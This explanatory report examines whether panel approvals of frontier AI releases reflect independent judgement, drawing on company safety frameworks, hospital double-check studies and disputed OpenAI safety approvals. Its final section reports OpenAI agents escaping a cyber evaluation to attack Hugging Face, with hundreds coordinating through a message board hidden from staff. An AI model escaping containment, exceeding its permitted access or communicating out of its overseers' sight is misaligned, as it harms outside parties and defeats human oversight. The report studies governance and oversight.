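# Whether approval of AI safety decisions by several reviewers is genuinely independent review

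## What counts as independent review of an AI safety decision?

Independent review of an AI safety decision means that people other than those who proposed the decision examine it and are free to disagree. AI companies make such decisions whenever they finish a powerful model and must settle who may use it. They often report that a committee or several named officers approved the outcome. In some cases several people studied the evidence and came to the same conclusion, and in others one person studied it and the rest added their names.

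In this invented example, a company has trained a new language model and wants to sell access to it. Its staff spend two months testing whether the model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, break into computer networks or evade the people supervising it, and they report the results in 200 pages. Five people must approve the release: a senior safety researcher, the head of security, the head of product, the general counsel and an outside biologist hired for this review. The safety researcher reads the whole report and writes a two-page summary that ends by recommending release. The other four read only the summary. All five sign, and the company announces that a five-member panel reviewed the model's safety.

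The tests in this story are safety evaluations, which measure a model's capabilities and tendencies relevant to serious harm. The choice to let the public, or only the company's own staff, use the model is a release decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about internal releases than public ones, although the most advanced systems often go to staff first. A company may also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

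A company usually sets out the rules for this in a safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, ties safeguards to two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to new rules in California and the European Union. A sign-off is the recorded approval of a named person or group. The hypothetical release has five sign-offs, but only one person read the report.

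### Three kinds of independence

Review can be independent in three ways, and a panel can have any one of them without the others. A reviewer has independence of interest when she has no stake in the outcome and does not answer to anyone who does. She has independence of judgement when she forms her view before learning the other reviewers' views. She has independence of evidence when she examines the underlying material herself instead of relying only on someone else's summary.

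The outside biologist has only independence of interest. She owns no shares in the company, and her fee is the same whatever she decides. But all she knows about the tests comes from two pages written by the safety researcher, and she saw the recommendation before forming a view. However expert she is, she cannot notice if the researcher misread a result on page 140.

Small changes to the story produce the other combinations. Suppose the company removes the recommendation from the summary and asks five of its own managers, whose bonuses all depend on the launch, to write down yes or no in separate rooms. These managers have independence of judgement, but each has a stake in the answer and all have seen only the same two pages. Or suppose the five managers first hear the safety researcher explain why she thinks the model is safe, and then each work through the full report and the test transcripts.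 They now have independence of evidence, but their bonuses still depend on the launch and they heard her verdict before forming their own.

Reviewers can lack independence from the outcome or from one another, and these cause different problems. Five managers with a stake in the launch may each form their own judgement, yet all lean towards release. If five professors with no stake adopt one colleague's conclusion, the review avoids that bias but contains only one judgement. An employee can therefore add a real second judgement to a review, even where an outsider would be wrong to call the review an independent audit.

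Companies sometimes describe their internal audit teams as independent because those teams have some separation from the people who build products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such teams are not independent enough on their own, and that credible assurance has to come from third parties. A fixed fee doesn't guarantee a third party's independence, since an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding.

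Software engineers worked with similar distinctions decades ago. The US National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software, split independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Managerial independence means that the checkers sit outside the organisation that builds the software and choose for themselves what to test. Financial independence means that the builders do not control the checkers' budget. One safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial but not financial independence, because it reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle program, but drew part of its money from that program. The report warned that checkers who work inside the development team and share its meetings and checklists can face peer pressure and risk "unconsciously approving faulty group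 decisions".

For the committee, technical independence covers both judgement and evidence. Reviewers must not have developed the system, and must form their understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. They should also have their own test tools, or run extra tests on any tools they share, because a faulty shared tool can hide the same error from everyone. Separate testing matters for AI because even a reviewer who reads every page of the 200-page report depends on the evaluators' choice of questions and on how hard they tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate the company's preselected approach. Reviewers' evidence becomes more independent as they move from the summary to the full report, then to the raw transcripts, and finally to tests they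 design and run themselves.

Being external does not determine how closely a reviewer examines a safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which outsiders examined the argument itself, in this case Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to failings specific to the company. Because they were outsiders who also read the argument closely, this one review cannot show how much each factor contributed to what they found.

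The evaluators in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) are more restricted, according to their critics. OpenAI announced that it would embed assessors from four outside organisations and give them access to some internal tools and models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that this access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. The dispute is about access to evidence, which assessors can lack even when they are separate from the company.

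Hospitals offer better measurements of independent judgement than AI companies do. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* defines an independent second check as one in which both people verify the information separately, without knowing each other's result. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did an independent double-check for 36 of them (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, which the researchers call a primed check. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete double-check or none.

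On paper, compliance was very high. But where the rules required double-checking, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). That interval is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none, and 36 independent checks are too few to show what independence would have achieved. Nurses who double-checked when no rule required it did make fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). They may have taken a check more seriously because they had chosen it, but an observational study cannot rule out that they chose it in different circumstances.

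Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label, and a double check as the same comparison made twice. They argue against counting checks by the number of people involved. One of their examples is a count of pills. A colleague who is asked to confirm a nurse's number already has the answer in mind, but one who counts the pills and writes down the total before seeing the nurse's count produces a second piece of evidence.

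Pfeiffer and colleagues distinguish comparing information from what they call a plausibility review, in which a professional uses her own knowledge to judge whether something makes sense. They hold that independence is unimportant for a plausibility review, and that people instead need a calm place without interruptions. Much of a safety review is a plausibility review, because someone has to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough, or whether a poor score on a virology test reflects weak ability or a badly written test. But the exemption probably does not extend to AI release decisions, so hearing the safety researcher's verdict first could still do harm. Their example is a nurse who realises that a drug needs a different carrier solution, which she knows from her training. Release reviewers often have no settled answer to rely on, so a respected colleague's verdict is likely to influence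 them more.

### Panels in name only

A nominal panel review is recorded as the work of several people but in practice depends on one of them. In the invented release, for example, the safety researcher was the lead reviewer, the member whose judgement the others may be following. The other four deferred to her, meaning they approved because she had.

Reviewers can all agree and still be independent, since five people who each read a clear report ought to agree. A more useful test is whether another reviewer could have found a serious result that the researcher had overlooked. In the invented case nobody could have, because nobody else had read the report. If the head of security had read the chapter on computer break-ins for himself, the panel would have contained two judgements on that chapter and one on everything else.

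Reviews can lose their independence without anyone acting in bad faith. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports observations of nurses on children's wards, where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checking had developed as a practical way to satisfy this rule, and the researchers judged it "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and some thought a second check unnecessary when they knew both the patient and the medicine. One asked why she should go through the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Reviewers at a company that releases a slightly improved model every few weeks could stop reading what they approve for the same reason.

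People may also disagree about what a second signature is for. According to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, many practitioners think the main purpose of double-checking is to share responsibility for safe use. Sharing blame does not help anyone find a mistake, but a panel member who thinks this way can sign without reading the report and feel she has done her duty, because she has accepted part of the blame if things go wrong.

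Five signatures can also come from an open division of labour. Suppose the five signatories had split the work from the start: the biologist answers for the virus tests, the head of security for protecting the model against theft, the general counsel for legal compliance, the head of product for the safeguards that customers meet, and the safety researcher for the remaining tests. The company labels each signature with the part it covers, so readers know that only one person checked each part. This may be a sensible use of everyone's time, since a lawyer who spends a week on virology transcripts will probably catch little. But an error in the virus tests is no easier to catch than if one expert had been the only reviewer.

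The labels must also be clear to the people who sign. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compared infusion policies across English hospitals, and staff at one hospital trust recognised that their own policy was ambiguous. Its drafters meant the second signature to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings. The nurses who discussed it thought the signature confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. Under such a policy, a form can carry two signatures even though nobody checked the pump settings a second time.

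Splitting the work among specialists also creates a risk that none of them will check something important. Brundage and colleagues propose that when subcontractors supply the expertise, a lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Partly for that reason, they favour requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, and they cite research from financial auditing in which such a requirement improved results. A signature can strengthen the lead auditor's sense of responsibility, but it does not add another person's judgement.

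An advisory group differs from a nominal panel because the record openly leaves the decision to someone else. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations under the oversight of a board committee. Such advisers do not authorise a release, since it can go ahead over their objections. The number of judgements behind their advice depends on how they prepare it. Five advisers who each study the report and write separate opinions give the decision-maker five judgements, but if four of them adopt the fifth member's draft without reading it, the advice comes from a nominal panel, even though it is clear that the executive decides.

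### What a reader takes five signatures to mean

A board member, a regulator or a member of the public usually sees the names and little else, and naturally takes five signatures as five checks. That reader will suppose that a mistake had to get past five people. In a nominal review it had to get past one, and the other four signatures made it no more likely that anyone would find it. (Even five real checks are worth less than they seem if all five reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.)

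Financial auditors have long known a version of this problem. Brundage and colleagues use the established term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job auditors actually have. A nominal panel adds a further gap, because its members have not done even the job the record credits to them. A board that believes five people searched the report for errors has little reason to pay for another reader or delay a launch. It may approve because the panel approved, and a regulator may then rely on the board's approval, so that all three bodies have accepted the model as safe based on one person's reading.

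More detailed sign-offs would help if they included the relevant details. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee for decisions to withhold research findings that could help someone do harm. The committee would include a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, its members would sign a public log under their own names, and for certain claims the chair would attest that they had worked through the required criteria in good faith. A reader would then know who decided, on what criteria, and that at least one member had no part in the study. To know how many independent judgements were made, the reader would also need to know what each member examined and whether each had formed a view before hearing the others. In the invented case, the company could have supplied most of that information in one sentence, saying that the safety researcher read the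 full report and the other four relied on her summary and recommendation.

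## Who approves releases at the leading AI companies, and what do their rules say about independence?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees test a new model and write up the results, and senior executives decide whether to release it. The two companies differ in who reviews the results before that decision and who can overturn it. Google DeepMind used to name the councils that reviewed its safety decisions, but its newer framework does not.

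### OpenAI's route from test results to release

OpenAI's most detailed rules are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. They apply to every frontier model it plans to release, to powerful agents that only its own staff will use, and to changes that make an earlier safety report outdated. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs all the evidence and isn't bound by the scores. It can also request more evidence through a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

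When a model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a different form of release. OpenAI wants the group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

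OpenAI's leadership has the final say and can decide without the SAG's participation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies' rules, quotes the passage of OpenAI's framework that allows this. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

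On paper the SAG has good access to evidence. Its duties include reviewing the reports and "all other relevant materials", and it can order new tests. But the duty to review belongs to the group, so one member's close reading could satisfy it.

The SAG's independence of interest is weaker, because its members are leaders of the company whose product they are reviewing. They may, but need not, ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI promises third-party evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it and when evaluation is "available and feasible". The SAG also approves the threat models on which the capability thresholds are based, so it applies standards it has approved itself.

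OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, which gives staff a chance to object. But a single statement of reasons for the whole group may not show how many members worked through the evidence or whether any disagreed.

### The SAG in OpenAI's newer documents

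The SAG has a much smaller role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG approves threat models, makes decisions about thresholds and judges whether safeguards are sufficient. In the newer document, OpenAI promises a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, "as informed by recommendations" from the SAG and from external experts, "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether "as available and appropriate" applies to both or only to the experts.

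The newer framework also doesn't identify the person or group that approves a release. It makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for legal compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland responsible in the EU, and it gives oversight for European purposes to the Irish company's board. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, regards the Frontier Governance Framework as a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. Its concern is partly legal, because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but say it is unclear what would count as a violation. When OpenAI published the newer framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation"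 of its approach to the most serious risks, and the reference to Appendix B supports this. The SAG has therefore kept its duties under company policy, but OpenAI has left most of them out of the document it is most clearly legally accountable for.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also out of date. The 2025 version did not yet specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity but had not updated the framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework. In the meantime, reviewers had no published standard for Critical safeguards to use in judging Astra's.

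OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the SAG receives the Capabilities Report on every covered model. The looser wording may mean that the SAG now sees only some of a larger number of decisions, or it may be an imprecise summary of unchanged rules. A blog post is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped a requirement, but an auditor would want to know which releases the SAG reviewed after that date.

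OpenAI is also extending written review to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It was still writing a framework to turn this into rules. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first embedded evaluators.

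There is also a dispute about the employees who produce the findings. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). According to the report, senior members had moved to other teams, where they took responsibility for areas such as cyber and biological threats.

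An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) initially reported the closure and later added the denial. The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation, since both describe specialists leading separate risk areas. If those specialists no longer work as one team, fewer people may compare findings across areas before they reach the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

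### The board committee that can delay a release

In 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent board committee. The SSC, along with the full board, has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, even if OpenAI's executives want to proceed (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee when it became independent.

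The SSC became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The SSC is now a committee of the foundation's board and can require safeguards or stop a release.

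The foundation appoints the corporation's directors, but the two boards have almost the same members. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Kolter would sit only on the foundation's board, with the right to observe the corporation's board meetings. The other three SSC members also sat on the corporation's board, so they oversaw launches by a company they directed. The legal duty to consider only the mission reduces this conflict, but the three members still have to separate the two roles in their own minds.

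The agreements required OpenAI to name, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not yet done so. OpenAI had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both men run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, which the critics see as a possible conflict of interest.

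In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback.

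This testimony is the strongest public evidence that OpenAI's approvals can involve more than one judgement, because a committee that approved whatever management brought to it would not have asked for delays. But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant or what worried the committee. The SAG may have raised the same concerns first, in which case the SSC enforced an existing judgement rather than adding a new one.

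The committee's access to evidence is harder to assess. In 2024 OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would also receive regular technical reports and meet representatives of the safety and security teams. The executives whose decisions the SSC oversees therefore choose much of what it hears. Its members can ask for more, and Kolter's testimony shows that they do, but they must first suspect that something is missing.

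All the SSC's members are part-time, and having its own staff could help the committee examine evidence for itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the corporation, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The committee may still have help, since OpenAI publishes little about the committee's resources and the restructuring agreements oblige the corporation to provide what the foundation reasonably needs. But if the corporation's own employees provided that help, the committee would have more time to study the evidence without being much more independent of the people who produced it.

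The SSC's role in writing the rules may also have shrunk. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve a planned framework covering model development and launches. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal department oversees changes, and the SSC sees material updates "for oversight". Approving a rule gives a committee more power than being shown it, but these are separate documents, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI took a power away.

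### Anthropic's two deciders

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of May 2025, staff sent a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and these two officers would "make the ultimate determination". The Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive who oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer was mainly a decision-maker or a check on the people who decide. The two approvals are separate judgements only if the officer studies the reports and is willing to refuse the chief executive.

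Others were informed of the decision but did not make it. Anthropic's board, which approved the policy itself, received the two reports, as did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Before a deployment, the Trust also received the decision and any feedback from staff and outsiders, so it could learn of objections that the two officers had overruled. Stelling and colleagues credit the Trust with oversight but do not say its consent was required.

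Anthropic also committed to a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer would check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that both officers had received the reports and made a decision, but not that the decision was sound. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised a way to take reports about that officer's conduct to board members, so that the officer would not handle them.

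In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of the policy, which dropped the earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally, and explained why at length. The scores and provisions given here come from version 2.2, so they may not describe who approves Anthropic's models now or the outside review it now promises. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than version 2.2.

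### Google DeepMind's unnamed reviewers

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three possible reviewing bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so review by one council might have been enough. Version 3.0 replaced all three names with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for advice and challenge as a result.

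The same councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which group should have reviewed a release. They therefore cannot ask who sits on that group or whether its members answer to the people launching the product. The commitments to outside review are also weak. Google DeepMind treats external advice on its safeguards as optional.

Some companies are more specific. Microsoft assigns authority over risk to designated senior executives and subjects its framework to internal audit, though it is unclear whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only compliance with procedure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, names the four posts that make up its Frontier AI Governance Board and commits to annual external audits of compliance. Google DeepMind would therefore not be the first company to name its reviewers.

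### Scores for oversight

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, compared the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published them under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and the researchers marked down phrases such as "we may consider". Governance was one of four equally weighted parts of the assessment.

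The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic had the highest at 49%, and Google DeepMind was among the lowest.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Ability to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
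| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% |

OpenAI also scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the SAG, against Anthropic's 10%. These scores are based on what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. They also caution that they checked whether a process was present, not how good it was. A committee whose members all sign one colleague's opinion could therefore score the same 90% as one whose members read carefully. None of the governance criteria specifically covers whether reviewers form their views separately.

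One researcher scored governance first, and two others then reviewed the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. In the hospital studies' terms, this was closer to a primed check than an independent one, because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores. The team published its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can redo the work. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which ranked second of the twelve for governance, at 38%.

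### Rules for the individual reviewer

An approval by several people is more likely to reflect several separate judgements if the rules require that members record their views separately, step aside when they have a conflict of interest, have any dissent written down, and can examine the raw evidence. The table gives the provision in each company's rules that comes closest to each requirement. OpenAI keeps its detailed decision-making practices in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, so "none in main text" does not rule out a provision there. "Unclear" means that the provisions Stelling and colleagues discuss do not settle the point.

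| Rules | Separate judgements | Recusal | Recorded dissent | Access to raw evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None in main text | None in main text | SAG's decision and reasoning documented; no rule on dissent in main text | SAG reviews reports and other relevant materials, and can order tests |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None | None | Written justification for accepting risk; no rule on dissent | None |
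| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Two officers decide; unclear whether separately | Only for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Trust receives staff feedback; unclear whether dissent must be recorded | Officers, board and Trust receive reports; raw data unclear |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Unclear; reviewers unnamed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

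## What do documented cases show about approvals that were missing or leaned on one person?

Rules for reviewers only help if a model reaches the reviewers and they examine it. In the best-known disputes at OpenAI, former executives and directors say that a model or feature went ahead without approval, or that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described an approval or an exemption that did not exist. The public doesn't know who made OpenAI's decisions before its models attacked another company in July 2026. The clearest account of a group relying on one person comes from outside AI, in the investigation of the space shuttle *Columbia* accident.

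### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

In 2022 and 2023, the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft group, reviewed OpenAI's new models before release. Microsoft was an early investor in OpenAI and was building the models into its own products. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversees the chief executive. Former insiders and reporters describe three occasions when someone bypassed the safety board or misreported its position.

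One case was a 2022 test in India, where Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in a new version of its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI had released the model. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman that the safety board had not yet approved the model. They added that Microsoft first denied that the test had happened, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Windows Central, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

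Nobody claims that the safety board approved this test, so there is no panel approval whose independence could be questioned. It is less clear who let the test go ahead. Microsoft may have acted without OpenAI's agreement, or someone at OpenAI may have agreed while knowing that the review was unfinished. It is also unclear whether the board's rules covered a trial in one country or only a general release.

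In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions planned for GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, gave a similar account, relayed in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. He said Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had not approved the most controversial features.

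The two accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent evidence, since both could come from Toner's own recollection. Altman may have had an innocent reason for what he told the directors. He could have misunderstood a partial approval or expected the other two to follow. Toner was skeptical of such explanations. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman could always find "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when the directors raised a concern.

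Of the OpenAI episodes, this one comes closest to an approval that leaned on one person. If Toner had not asked for the papers, the directors would have believed, on Altman's word alone, that the safety board had cleared all three additions. But Altman was reporting the safety board's decision, not making it for the board. The accounts do not describe how the safety board's members decided to approve the one addition they did clear. They may have studied it separately or followed a colleague.

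Altman's silence could also mislead the directors. Toner said in the same interview that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis has close ties to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. She works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her complaint matches Toner's. Both women were describing what the directors knew, and neither remark shows whether the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed ChatGPT.

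### Murati's testimony and Altman's answer

The third episode became public through *Musk v. Altman*, where in May 2026 the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

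Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports her testimony that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. The model then reportedly went through the safety board. If so, the review took place because one executive went to the person whose opinion Altman had cited. If she had accepted the exemption, the company could have recorded a legal judgement that its lawyers had never made.

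Murati's testimony is stronger evidence of the mismatch between what the two men told her than of Altman's intentions. She knew first-hand what each man said to her, but she did not witness any exchange between them. Lawyers often give conditional answers, and a chief executive in a hurry might hear "probably not required" as "not required", though Murati plainly did not think that had happened.

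Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a more serious claim. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. If Murati meant the same model, the two accounts conflict, because in hers the review eventually happened. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Molo's facts were true and had no evidence of his own about the review.

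Schizer's point still matters for auditors. They should not excuse a skipped review just because the model caused no harm, since nobody knew the outcome when the company decided.

Asked about testimony that depicted him as dishonest, Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Molo also asked whether he was completely trustworthy and cited the former directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). In these answers, Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty but did not explain the alleged exemption or the features that the safety board had not approved.

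OpenAI's new directors commissioned a law firm to examine why their predecessors fired Altman in November 2023. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported the firm's finding that the firing resulted from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The new board unanimously backed Altman. The firm's finding counts against the idea that the old board fired him because it thought a particular model was dangerous. But a chief executive can misstate what a safety panel approved even when the product is safe, so the finding does not contradict Toner, who told the jury that the directors had acted on a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

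The verdict does not settle these disputes either. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the jury found against Musk. His suit was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the jury did not have to decide what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used Murati and Toner mainly to attack Altman's credibility. For that purpose, they had little need to establish who on the safety board had read what.

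Most of the witnesses had some reason to be critical. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley had voted to fire Altman and left the board when he came back, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, which makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as hostility toward him. The evidence that OpenAI's leadership gave colleagues unreliable accounts of safety approvals is fairly strong, although the details of each episode remain in dispute. McCauley described the effect on the directors: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

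### Who let the Hugging Face evaluation continue?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had at least two earlier chances to stop the test, according to a chronology that Not For Private Gain compiled largely from the company's disclosures.

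On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity by the agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, and one team had noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. Rebuilding the crashed service happened to wipe the message board, but the agents found another way to communicate three days later.

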